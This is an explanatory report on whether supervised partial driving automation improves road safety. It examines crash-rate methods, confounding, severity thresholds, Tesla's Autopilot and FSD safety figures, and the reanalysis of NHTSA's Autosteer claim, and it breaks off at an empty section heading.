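# Crash data on whether supervised partial automation improves road safety

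## What partial automation is and how its crash rate can be measured

Partial automation steers, brakes and accelerates a car continuously while the driver watches the road and takes over when needed. Carmakers have sold it since the mid-2010s, and by 2023 it was available on more than half of new US models, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), a research body funded by US car insurers. Whether it prevents crashes is still in dispute. In *Advanced driver assistance*, the institute's overview of the field, Mueller writes that "we don't know if it improves safety."

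Partial automation could make driving safer or more dangerous. Drivers who use adaptive cruise control, one component of these systems, tend to follow at longer distances and change lanes less, and automatic lane centering could in principle keep a car from starting to drift off the road. But a driver with little to do gets bored and stops watching. Finding out which effect is larger takes data, and the answer depends heavily on how researchers count crashes and what they divide the count by.

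### The levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 the human does everything. A Level 1 system takes over one part of the task for extended periods. Adaptive cruise control, for example, holds a chosen speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the one ahead. Level 2, which SAE calls partial driving automation, combines continuous speed control with continuous steering. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a human must be ready to take over. Level 4 needs no human within a limited area, as with Waymo's driverless taxis. Level 5 would work everywhere but does not exist.

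The important boundary for road safety is between Levels 2 and 3, because the human stops being the driver at Level 3. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, summarizes Level 2 in *Levels of Automation* as "You drive, you monitor." The SAE chart reproduced in PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) states that people using such a system are driving even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering.

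An SAE level applies to whichever feature is on at a given moment, so a "Level 2 car" with the system off counts as an ordinary car. SAE also defines the driver's role by the system's design, so someone who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. A crash rate for partial automation therefore measures the system and its driver together, including drivers who supervise it badly.

Tesla sells two Level 2 systems. Autopilot is the older one and is meant mainly for highways. FSD (Supervised), called FSD below, works on nearly all roads and is sold in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. FSD stands for "Full Self-Driving", but the system needs a supervising driver at all times, so *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an interview study of 17 FSD users, classes it as Level 2. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and BMW's Driving Assistant Plus are more limited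 highway systems, but they matter here because researchers have years of crash records for them. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways, but drivers must still watch the road. Apart from FSD, these systems are usually used in free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather, as described in SAE Update (2022), the standards body's magazine.

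### Crash avoidance features

The same cars nearly always have crash avoidance features too, which warn the driver or intervene only when a crash threatens. The best known is automatic emergency braking (AEB). SAE leaves these features out of its levels because a momentary intervention does not change who is driving. IIHS notes that most people leave crash avoidance features on all the time, whereas they have to switch partial automation on and do so only occasionally. Mueller reports that when researchers inspected more than 2,000 cars arriving at dealerships in 2023, AEB was active in 93% of the cars that had it.

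The benefit of AEB is well established. An IIHS study that Mueller cites found that a collision warning combined with automatic braking cut rear-end crashes in half, while the warning alone cut them by 27%. PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA, found almost the same benefit in a much larger data set, which matched factory equipment records to police reports from 16 states. In its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), cars with AEB ran into the car ahead 49.1% less often, and 55.3% less often when only crashes with moderate or worse injuries were counted. The effect grew from 44% to 53% as the technology matured.

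Other features reduce crashes less, or the estimates disagree. IIHS found that AEB with pedestrian detection reduced pedestrian crashes by 27%, while PARTS found 8.5%. In the PARTS data, lane departure warning combined with lane keeping, which steers a drifting car back into its lane, reduced single-vehicle road-departure crashes by 5.3%. The reduction was 4.4% for cars that also had lane centering. It is a little surprising that this figure was not higher, since lane centering is one of the two parts of a Level 2 system, but PARTS knew only what equipment each car had, and drivers may have switched it off.

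Researchers studying partial automation can mistakenly credit it with preventing crashes that AEB prevented. If they compare cars that have both systems with older cars that have neither, rear-end crashes will be about half as frequent in the newer cars even if partial automation has no effect.

### Crash rates and what distorts them

A crash count means little without the amount of driving that produced it, so researchers divide the count by exposure to get a crash rate. Exposure is the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened, usually measured in miles or in insured vehicle years (one car insured for one year). Dividing one group's crash rate by another's gives a rate ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means the first group's rate is half the second's, and 1 means the rates are the same.

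A rate ratio can mislead. Suppose drivers crash once per million miles on highways and three times per million miles on city streets, a partial automation system changes neither rate, and drivers use it mostly on highways.

| | Highway miles | Street miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System engaged | 9 million | 1 million | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1.2 |
| Driven by hand | 3 million | 7 million | 3 + 21 = 24 | 2.4 |

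The rate ratio is 1.2 / 2.4 = 0.5. A system with no effect on safety appears to prevent half of all crashes, purely because it is used on easier miles.

This is confounding, which occurs when the compared groups differ in something besides the system that also affects crashes. The confounder here is road class, or the type of road, and the solution is to compare the groups on the same class of road. Both groups crash once per million miles on highways and three times per million miles on streets, so the ratio is 1 on both. Confounding can also make a helpful system look harmful, as could happen if drivers used the system mainly in heavy traffic.

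Road class is only the most obvious confounder. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on how to judge automated systems after their release, argues that accounting for mileage is a real improvement over raw crash counts but isn't enough, because geography and operating conditions have to match too. Some confounders are hard to guess in advance. IIHS found that Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely than other Rogues to have decent headlights, and its earlier work had shown that headlights rated acceptable cut single-vehicle night crashes by about 15% compared with those rated poor.

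The mileage is often unknown. PARTS therefore uses quasi-induced exposure, which substitutes a second kind of crash for miles. The researcher picks control crashes that the feature should not affect and assumes that their number rises and falls with how much the cars are driven. If the ratio of striking crashes to control crashes is half as high for cars with AEB as for cars without it, the estimated reduction is 50%. The method works only to the extent that the feature does not affect the control crashes.

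### Three comparisons that people mix up

Claims about partial automation rest on three different comparisons, and it is easy to quote the result of one as the answer to another.

The most direct question is whether a mile driven under partial automation is less likely to end in a crash than a mile driven by hand. One way to address it is to compare driving with the system engaged and driving with it off in the same cars. Tesla calls its own version of this the "most direct and statistically valid" approach, on the grounds that the cars and the data collection are the same on both sides. The comparison removes differences between makes of car but not differences between trips, which produced the spurious halving in the example above.

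Crash rates also depend on how "engaged" is defined. A driver who sees trouble coming may grab the wheel a second before impact, turning the system off. Analysts therefore usually count a crash as engaged if the system was on at the time or within a stated number of seconds beforehand, and the length of that window affects which crashes count. Outsiders can rarely check whether a system was on at the time of a crash, and neither IIHS nor PARTS could. A federal order requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving automation, but not the miles driven.

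Another method compares cars that have the system with similar cars that lack it, over all their driving. This tests whether fitting partial automation to a car reduces its crashes, which is closer to what an insurer or a regulator wants to know. Because the comparison includes miles driven with the system on and off, drivers' choices about when to use it don't bias the result. Differences in which cars people buy still can, as the Rogue's headlights illustrate.

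Comparing total crashes dilutes a system's effect. If a system halves crashes while it is on, but drivers use it only in conditions that account for a tenth of their crashes, the car's total falls by just 5%, which a study could easily miss. Systems confined to highways can have only a limited effect on the total. Mueller cites an IIHS calculation that even if automation drove every interstate mile without a crash, deaths would fall by 17% and injuries by 9%. A null result from this comparison is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a highway system is ineffective while on, though it is fair evidence that the system does little for overall safety.

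The remaining comparison is between equipped cars and the average car on the road. It shows whether people in equipped cars crash less than motorists in general, but very little about why. Cars with partial automation are newer than average and have AEB, and their owners and routes differ from everyone else's. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) lists driving environment, vehicle age and inconsistent definitions of severity as reasons why national crash rates make a poor benchmark. The rate ratio could well be below 1 even if partial automation had no effect. Some published figures compare the crash rate for engaged miles alone with the national average, which combines the problems of this comparison with those of the engaged-miles comparison.

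The same system could come out well on one of these comparisons and show nothing on another without anybody having made a mistake.

### What counts as a crash

Crash rates also depend on how severe a crash must be to count. The loosest threshold is any contact, even a scraped bumper. Stricter ones require a police report, a vehicle that needs towing, a deployed airbag, an injury or a death. A crash can meet a later threshold in this list without meeting all the earlier ones, since a car can injure a pedestrian and drive away undamaged.

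NHTSA runs three databases that cover different levels of crash severity. It describes the Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS) as a sample of police-reported crashes of every severity, which it uses to estimate national totals. The Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS) covers only police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) has recorded every fatal crash since 1975, so it has no sampling error.

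The totals below come from NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026) and, for towed vehicles, from its *Overview of the 2023 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2024). The last column is each year's national mileage (about 3.3 trillion miles in 2024) divided by the number of crashes.

| Threshold | Database | US crashes in a year | Miles driven per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
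| Police-reported | CRSS | 6,180,241 (2024) | 0.53 million |
| Towed vehicle | CISS | 2,555,023 (2023) | 1.27 million |
| Injury, not fatal | CRSS | 1,676,700 (2024) | 1.96 million |
| Fatal | FARS | 36,297 (2024) | 91 million |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 170, so applying one threshold to a fleet and another to all other vehicles can greatly distort the ratio between them. Tesla's threshold for "major collisions" is an airbag crash, meaning one severe enough to deploy an airbag or another single-use restraint. None of the three databases uses this threshold for inclusion, and Tesla treats CISS as the closest match.

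The same table counts crashes, while a carmaker counts its own cars that crash, and a two-car collision is one crash but involves two vehicles. NHTSA's *Overview of the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025) gives 2,879,549 crashes for 2024, but much of the apparent increase from 2023 may come from CISS widening its scope to include crashes that killed or visibly injured a pedestrian or cyclist, whether or not a vehicle was towed. Injury severity in these records is imprecise because police officers without medical training usually assign it at the scene.

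*The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), written for NHTSA, estimates that police have no record of about 60% of property-damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes. The unrecorded share shrinks as injuries get worse and reaches zero for the most severe. State reporting laws are part of the reason. Arizona requires a police report for damage of $300 or more, Hawaii for damage of $3,000 or more, and Pennsylvania only when a vehicle needs towing.

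These percentages are less certain than their frequent repetition suggests. They rely on interviews from 2009 and 2010 with about 2,300 households that had recently had a crash. Respondents said they had not reported about 36% of the vehicles damaged in crashes without injuries. The estimate rose to 60% because insurance records contained many more such vehicles than either the survey or the police data.

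If the estimate is about right, the true number of property-damage crashes is about 2.5 times the police figure, and that of injury crashes about 1.5 times. A car that electronically logs every bump will therefore seem less safe than it is when compared with a benchmark from police reports. The correction matters much less for crashes with serious injuries, which is a reason to prefer severe crashes when comparing different data sources. But severe crashes are rare, so their rates are uncertain.

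### Why there is no randomised trial

Drivers choose when to switch on partial automation based on the road, weather, traffic, their mood and how much they trust the system. Most of these factors also affect the chance of a crash, which confounds comparisons between driving with the system on and off. Medical researchers deal with confounding by randomly assigning who gets a drug, so the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Research on partial automation has no equivalent, because even if researchers randomly assigned whether a driver uses the system on a given trip, the driver would still switch it off, and should, when faced with roadworks or blinding sun.

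Randomly assigning the system to cars would be more practical. Buyers of the same model would get the system or not by chance, and researchers would count all later crashes in both groups. This would control for the buyer's choice and for the headlights, but it would measure the effect of having the system available, diluted by driving done without it. The trial would also need to be large. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a 20% reduction takes about 350 crashes in the group without the system. At national rates, that requires on the order of 200 million miles per group for police-reported crashes, roughly a year's driving for 15,000 cars. For fatal crashes, it requires around 30 billion miles per group, about the distance Tesla says its entire US fleet is driven manually in a year.

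## Tesla's quarterly Autopilot figures, 2018 to 2025

There is no randomised trial of Autopilot, so the public debate about it has relied heavily on three numbers that Tesla published every quarter. Its Vehicle Safety Report gave the average miles driven per crash for Teslas with Autopilot engaged, Teslas without it, and all US vehicles. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* quotes the last edition, for the third quarter of 2025, which reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, 993,000 miles without it and 702,000 miles nationally. On those numbers, Teslas using Autopilot crash about a sixth as often per mile as other Teslas and a ninth as often as the average US vehicle.

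Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), a reply to a Washington Post article, calls the data "incontrovertible". It says a Tesla using Autopilot is about ten times safer than the US average and five times safer than a Tesla driven without it.

### What Tesla counted and what it left out

Tesla's cars send their mileage and crash alerts to the company over the mobile network. *Tesla Autopilot Crash Data Shows Little To No Improvement For 2023* (Kane, 2024) reproduces Tesla's description of its method. Tesla counts only crashes that deploy an airbag, which it says happens in nearly any crash above about 12 mph. It attributes a crash to Autopilot if the system was on at impact or went off within the five seconds before, a sensible rule that, if anything, makes Autopilot look worse. Crashes count regardless of fault, and in more than 35% of Autopilot crashes another vehicle hit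 the Tesla from behind. The first edition, in October 2018, used a looser definition that included "crash-like" events, which Fox Business' *Tesla Autopilot drives better than humans, company stats reveal* describes as near misses.

Tesla isn't alerted to every crash, because a car can send an alert only if it has a signal and its antenna survives, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which summarizes a defect investigation into Autopilot. The investigators found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had missed. Missing crashes make both of Tesla's crash rates too low. The error is probably larger for Autopilot, since fast crashes on rural highways seem most likely to be missed, but nobody outside Tesla can say how much larger.

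A bigger problem was that Tesla's US average seems to have included milder crashes than its Autopilot figure. Up to 2021, Tesla put the US average at a little under 500,000 miles per crash, close to the national mileage per police-reported crash. Most police-reported crashes are too mild to fire an airbag, and NHTSA found that only 18% did so in 2021. InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021* gives the US average as 484,000 miles. Dividing that by 0.18 gives about 2.7 million miles per airbag crash, so the difference in severity alone could have inflated Autopilot's advantage more than fivefold. This correction is crude, because one crash can involve two cars and Tesla also counts crashes that fire only a seat-belt pretensioner.

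In later editions the average rose to 652,000 miles and then to 702,000. Better driving in the US can't explain so large a rise, so Tesla had probably changed its benchmark. The final figure is almost the same as the 699,000 miles in the FSD report that replaced the series, which Tesla calculates by counting vehicles involved in tow-away crashes.

Tesla never published the number of crashes, the number of miles or the types of road behind these averages. Kothari (2024), in *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts*, notes that Tesla also left out severity, fault and driving conditions, and gave no figures for FSD. Readers would need the crash counts to tell whether a change between two quarters is more than chance, and the road types to compare Autopilot with manual driving on the same class of road.

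### How the figures moved

The table gives Tesla's originally published figures for selected quarters, in millions of miles per crash. Trade-press articles such as InsideEVs' *Tesla Q2 Vehicle Safety Report Provides Updated Autopilot & Fire Data* and Electrek's *Tesla’s own data confirms Autopilot safety regressed in 2025* (2025) are useful records because Tesla later overwrote its early figures.

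| Quarter | With Autopilot | Without Autopilot | US average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2018 | 3.34 | 1.92 | 0.492 | Fox Business |
| Q2 2019 | 3.27 | 2.19 with crash avoidance features, 1.41 without | 0.498 | InsideEVs |
| Q4 2022 | 4.85 | 1.40 | 0.652 | Tesla |
| Q1 2024 | 7.63 | 0.955 | 0.670 | Electrek |
| Q3 2024 | 7.08 | 1.29 | 0.670 | Kothari |
| Q1 2025 | 7.44 | 1.51 | 0.702 | Electrek |
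| Q2 2025 | 6.69 | 0.963 | 0.702 | Electrek |
| Q3 2025 | 6.36 | 0.993 | 0.702 | Collision Repair Mag |

Autopilot's crash rate has a seasonal pattern. In Tesla's original figures, it rose between the third and fourth quarters by 15% in 2018, 42% in 2019, 33% in 2020 and 15% in 2021. Kane suggests that shorter days and worse weather may be the reasons. Comparing a quarter with the same quarter of another year is therefore safer. The pattern isn't reliable, though, as Autopilot's crash rate was lowest in the first quarter of 2024, which is mostly winter.

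Miles per crash without Autopilot changed in ways that weather can hardly explain. The figure rose from 0.955 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 1.45 million in the second, then fell from 1.51 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.963 million in the second. With some 30 billion manual miles driven a year, each quarterly figure should be based on thousands of crashes, and chance should move it by only a percent or two. *Tesla Autopilot Data Shows Improved Q1 2024* (Kane, 2024) suggests that the figure was poor in early 2024 because drivers were using Autopilot for more of the easy miles and driving the hard ones manually. That could cause a slow decline but not a 50% recovery a quarter later. A change in how Tesla collected or sorted its data seems more likely, though this is a guess.

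### How highway driving produces a gap

Nedelea (2025) points out in *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* that drivers probably use Autopilot mostly on highways. The figure for manual driving includes city streets as well. One researcher has estimated how large a gap this confounding by road type produces.

Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, took his data on road use from an MIT study of 28 instrumented cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, driven largely around Boston. Drivers in that study covered 93% of their Autopilot miles, but only 30% of their manual miles, on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more. He took the crash risk on each type of road from a national study that recorded 3,500 people driving their own cars from 2012 to 2014. Those drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off the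 freeway as on it.

If Autopilot has no effect and the freeway crash rate is set to 1, the average crash rate is 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07 with Autopilot and 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71 with manual driving. The rate ratio is 0.63, so Autopilot would seem to prevent 37% of crashes even though it had no effect.

Tesla's figures from mid-2018 to early 2021 showed an average of 43% fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than with crash avoidance features alone. After Goodall adjusted both rates to the same mix of roads, the difference shrank to 10%. In two of the 11 quarters, the adjusted rate was higher with Autopilot. He also found that adjusting for the age of Tesla owners, who are mostly middle-aged or older, would raise Tesla's crash rates by about 11%, which matters when comparing them with the average US driver's.

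The 10% is uncertain because the factor of 2.01 comes from all crashes serious enough for a police report, a much broader set than Tesla's. In the same national data, airbag crashes were no rarer on freeways (29 per 100 million miles, against 26 elsewhere), and adjusting with that ratio would leave Tesla's 43% roughly unchanged. But the airbag figures rest on only about nine crashes, too few to support a conclusion. The road adjustment also doesn't account for drivers often turning Autopilot off to change lanes or leave the highway. Both carry more risk than staying in lane, so even on a freeway Autopilot is used for the easier driving.

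Highway use probably doesn't explain the whole gap in later editions. If one type of road is twice as dangerous as the other, road type alone can make the crash rates differ by at most a factor of two, even if all the Autopilot miles are on the safer type and all the comparison miles are on the other. By the third quarter of 2025, Tesla's two figures differed by a factor of 6.4. Some of that gap could be a real benefit, and some probably comes from Tesla's change to the comparison group.

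### The January 2023 revision

Until early 2021 Tesla published three crash rates: with Autopilot engaged, without Autopilot but with crash avoidance features active, and with neither. From the second quarter of 2021 it published only two, for driving with and without "Autopilot technology". It published no new figures for most of 2022. The Star's *Tesla stopped reporting its Autopilot safety numbers online. Why?* (2022) notes that the reports stopped around the time NHTSA began requiring carmakers to report crashes. Tesla resumed publication in January 2023 and revised the figures for earlier quarters to fit the two categories.

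In *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, Goodall compared the old figures, preserved by the Internet Archive, with the new ones. He has worked as a paid expert witness for plaintiffs suing Tesla, but the comparison uses Tesla's published numbers and anyone can repeat it.

Tesla revised its past Autopilot rates without changing its definition of an Autopilot crash. The changes ranged from a 10.8% decrease for the second quarter of 2020 to a 12.7% increase for the third quarter of 2019, and averaged a 3.6% decrease. Tesla explained in a footnote that it had found events in which no airbag or restraint fired, events it had counted more than once, and invalid or duplicated mileage records.

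The merged rates for driving without Autopilot are harder to explain. Combining two groups gives an average weighted by each group's miles, which cannot be higher than both groups' rates. For the third quarter of 2019, Tesla originally reported 37.0 crashes per 100 million miles with crash avoidance features active and 54.9 without them. The merged rate should therefore be no higher than 54.9, but Tesla's merged figure was 64.1. In seven of the 11 quarters with three original rates, the merged rate was higher than both manual rates, and in an eighth it equaled the higher one.

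Tesla's explanation about duplicates could account for part of this, since deleting duplicated miles raises a crash rate, but it doesn't seem to account for all of it. The Autopilot rate for that quarter rose by 12.7% in the revision. Raising 54.9 by the same proportion gives 61.9, still short of 64.1, and even that assumes nobody drove with crash avoidance features on.

The second quarter of 2020 is one of the few in which the merged rate falls between the two original rates, so the share of miles driven with the features active can be calculated. The original rates were 44.1 with the features and 64.1 without, and the merged rate was 61.3, which gives a share of (64.1 − 61.3) / (64.1 − 44.1) = 0.14, or 14%. Such a low share is very hard to believe, because the cars switch AEB on at every start and drivers have to go through a menu to turn it off.

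*A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* considers several ways this could have happened. Tesla may have counted a mile as driven "with our active safety features" only if every feature was running, but no mile could have met that rule, because one feature works only below 10 mph and another only above 40 mph. Tesla may instead have required a minimum number of features, which some older cars may not have had. Or it may have left data out of the merged category. The category's 2021 label, "no Autosteer and active safety features", could mean driving with neither, which would exclude most ordinary manual driving. Goodall could not determine which explanation is right.

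Averaged over the 11 quarters, the original Autopilot rate was 43% below the rate for manual driving with crash avoidance features. The revised Autopilot rate is 62% below the merged manual rate, although the Autopilot rate barely changed (from 27.6 to 27.0 crashes per 100 million miles). If the merged group really consists mostly of driving without AEB and similar features, the new gap includes the benefit of those features as well as any benefit from Autopilot.

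### The claim that Autosteer cut airbag crashes by 40%

Missing mileage data had already undermined an earlier and more authoritative claim, made by NHTSA. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck in Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. Its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), also stated that Teslas' crash rate fell "by almost 40 percent" after Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, was installed.

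NHTSA had compared airbag crashes per mile before and after installation in 43,781 cars. This was a better design than Tesla later used for its quarterly figures, because it included all miles after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on. But the agency published neither the crash counts nor the mileage.

Quality Control Systems Corp., a small data analysis company in Maryland, asked for the data in February 2017, sued for it that June and received it in November 2018. Its 2019 paper, *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, reconstructs the calculation. NHTSA had counted 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed (1.33 per million miles) and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards (0.81 per million), a 39% drop in the crash rate.

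The problem was in the mileage data Tesla supplied. For most cars, the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after it differed or were missing.

| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Million miles counted before | Airbag crashes after | Million miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both present and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
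| Both present, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the later one present | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither present | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

For cars with only a later reading, NHTSA counted 15 crashes before installation but no miles. For cars with a gap between the readings, it ignored the miles in the gap, which totaled roughly 58 million, or 2.6 times the miles it did count before installation. The missing miles inflated the "before" crash rate much more than the "after" rate.

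As a rough calculation, excluding the 18 early crashes that have no matching mileage and assigning half of the 58 million missing miles to each period gives both periods a rate of about 0.72 crashes per million miles, which eliminates the 40% reduction. The even split is arbitrary, so this shows only that the estimated effect depends on the unrecorded miles, not that Autosteer had no effect.

In the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, the airbag crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This is weak evidence that Autosteer is dangerous. With 32 crashes before and 64 after, the 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of about 4% to more than a doubling. The sample also excludes cars wrecked before they could get Autosteer, which makes the "before" rate too low. On the other hand, some of the early miles predate the cars' AEB and collision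 warnings, which biases the comparison in Autosteer's favor. Quality Control Systems Corp. did not vouch for the data, and noted that its own statistical model implausibly linked more driving to fewer crashes.

NHTSA had begun calling its own assessment "cursory" by May 2018. After the reanalysis came out, the agency told Autocar that it was reviewing the work "with interest".

### Comparing Autopilot with itself over time

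Since the manual and national figures make poor benchmarks, Electrek argues that the quarterly series is mainly useful for comparing Autopilot with its own past. By that measure, Autopilot got worse in 2025. Compared with the same quarters a year earlier, miles per crash fell by 2.5% in the first quarter, 2.8% in the second and 10% in the third.

If drivers covered a billion miles on Autopilot in a quarter (a figure chosen only for illustration), there would be about 150 crashes, and chance would often produce year-to-year differences of about 10%. The first two declines are well within that range, and the third could be too. The rise from 3.34 million miles per crash in 2018 to more than 6 million in 2025 is too large to be chance, but it can't be credited to Autopilot alone. The cars and their crash avoidance features changed, and the roads where people used Autopilot may have too. Tesla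 also revised what it counted, at least at the start. The series is reasonable evidence that airbag crashes with Autopilot engaged did not become more common per mile between 2018 and 2025, provided Tesla's cars reported them equally well throughout.

Tesla's last quarterly Autopilot report covered the third quarter of 2025. Soon afterwards, Tesla launched its FSD report, which gives separate figures for highways and other roads. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) still quoted 6.36 million miles per crash for Autopilot.

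## Tesla's comparison of FSD with the average US driver

Tesla replaced its quarterly Autopilot figures with the FSD Vehicle Safety Report in November 2025, and claimed in the first edition that drivers using FSD have seven times fewer major collisions than the average US driver. The report improves on the old figures by giving the numbers of collisions and miles, separating highways from other roads, and explaining how Tesla calculates the national average, so outsiders can check much of the arithmetic. But most of the claimed advantage comes from the way Tesla calculates that average.

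### What Tesla counts

A major collision is an airbag crash, as in the Autopilot reports, and a minor collision is a weaker impact. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety data for European regulators, describes low-severity collisions as "near-deploy" events, in which the restraint control module registers an impact but doesn't deploy the restraints. Tesla still counts collisions regardless of fault. Koopman (2025), an autonomous-vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this good practice in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, although he is otherwise a severe critic of the report.

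As with Autopilot, Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. Each edition covers the latest twelve months, and Tesla said it would update the figures every quarter, according to TechCrunch's *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. Consecutive editions therefore share nine months of driving, so a change caused by new software shows up slowly.

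The February 2026 edition counted 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD in the US and Canada, or one per 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). Tesla put the US average at one per 660,000 miles, about eight times the FSD rate. With 830 collisions, chance could move the FSD rate by only about 7% either way, so it cannot explain the difference. However, the two rates may not measure the same thing.

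The claimed advantage has grown with each edition. The first put the US average at 699,000 miles per major collision and FSD at seven times that, which implies about 4.9 million miles. The FSD figure was 5.3 million in February and was unchanged when total FSD mileage passed 10 billion in the spring (Electrek, 2026). By July it was 5.5 million, according to IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026). That month, 于雷 and 云飞's *特斯拉发布影响力报告* (2026) reported that Tesla's annual Impact Report put FSD's major collision rate at an eighth of the US average and its minor collision rate at a seventh.

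Part of the rise from seven to eight came from a drop in the US average, from 699,000 to 660,000 miles per collision. The average may have dropped because Tesla switched to the 2024 edition of the federal crash survey, which has a wider scope.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that Tesla's claim stood at nine times the US average after the October 2026 edition. Motorhead, a newsletter writer critical of Tesla, argues that FSD's miles per collision have nevertheless fallen, even in Tesla's own reports. Nine times the US average of 660,000 miles per collision would be about 5.9 million miles, so a fall is hard to reconcile with the larger claim unless the US average has dropped again. Part of any fall could come from drivers using FSD on harder roads. Motorhead reports that the non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36% in the first edition to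 42% in October. At the first edition's crash rates, that shift alone would reduce FSD's overall miles per collision by about 7%.

### How Tesla calculates the US average

Tesla divides the federal estimate of all miles driven in the US by the number of vehicles involved in tow-away crashes, which it takes from CISS. The February edition used about 3.3 trillion miles and nearly 5 million vehicles.

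Tesla chose CISS as the closest federal match in severity, but a tow-away crash is a much broader category than an airbag crash. The way Tesla counts vehicles widens the difference. If one car rear-ends another, no airbag deploys, and only the first car is towed, the US average includes both vehicles as being in a major collision. If both cars were Teslas, Tesla would count neither unless another single-use restraint deployed.

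Two smaller mismatches disadvantage Tesla by making the US average look safer. The mileage used for that average includes heavy trucks and motorcycles, while CISS leaves out crashes in which no passenger vehicle needed towing. CISS also covers only crashes known to the police, though police probably know about nearly all crashes violent enough to deploy an airbag.

Neither federal source divides crashes and miles by road type in a way that matches Tesla's data, so Tesla estimates the split from its own cars. It calculates the ratio of the highway crash rate to the overall crash rate for manually driven Teslas, then applies that ratio to the US average. In the first edition, this split the US average of 699,000 miles per collision into 1.5 million on highways and 505,000 elsewhere. Tesla considers its fleet representative enough for this because it has more than three million cars spread across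 every state.

The result looks like a comparison between FSD and ordinary US highway driving, but it contains no information about how often other makes of car crash on highways. In miles per major collision, the calculation amounts to:

FSD highway ÷ US highway = (FSD highway ÷ manual Tesla highway) × (manual Tesla overall ÷ US overall)

Koopman gives the first edition's highway figures as 8.9 million miles per crash with FSD and 5 million for manually driven Teslas with crash avoidance features, a ratio of about 1.8. Multiplying this by about 3.3, the ratio between manually driven Teslas and the national average, gives the advertised highway advantage of 5.9. FSD cannot be responsible for the factor of 3.3 because it comes from cars driven manually.

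Tesla's benchmark for minor collisions has the same problem. Tesla multiplies the US major collision rate by the ratio of minor to major collisions among Teslas driven manually. Its claim that FSD has seven times fewer minor collisions therefore uses no national data on minor collisions, and any error in the major collision benchmark carries over in full.

### Matching airbag crashes with airbag crashes

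In May 2026 Reuters published an examination of Tesla's safety claims. Of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the company's method for the article, 10 said Tesla's report amounted to misleading marketing.

Before the FSD report existed, Tesla was claiming that its cars using FSD or Autopilot go ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. Its finance chief told investors this in July 2025, and the chair of its board repeated it that November. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups, so that severity matched, and the advantage fell from ten times to about three. Two other researchers checked the calculation and agreed with it. Tesla could have done the same, because the federal data it used also record whether an airbag deployed.

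NHTSA's totals support a correction of about this size. If airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes, as in 2021, then about 1.1 million of the 6.2 million such crashes in a year involve an airbag deployment. There were 2.9 million tow-away crashes in 2024, or 2.6 times as many. Counting every vehicle in a tow-away crash, including those whose airbags didn't deploy, would raise the factor.

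Benedetti does not think Teslas using these systems are three times safer, because he corrected only one of several flaws in Tesla's method. For its older claim, Tesla also combined FSD with Autopilot, whose miles are mostly on highways. When Tesla dropped Autopilot from the calculation in November 2025, its claim fell from ten times safer to seven.

The FSD report still compares airbag crashes with tow-away crashes, so Benedetti's correction should apply at least roughly. Dividing February's eightfold advantage by three reduces it to about 2.7-fold.

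### Newer cars on easier roads

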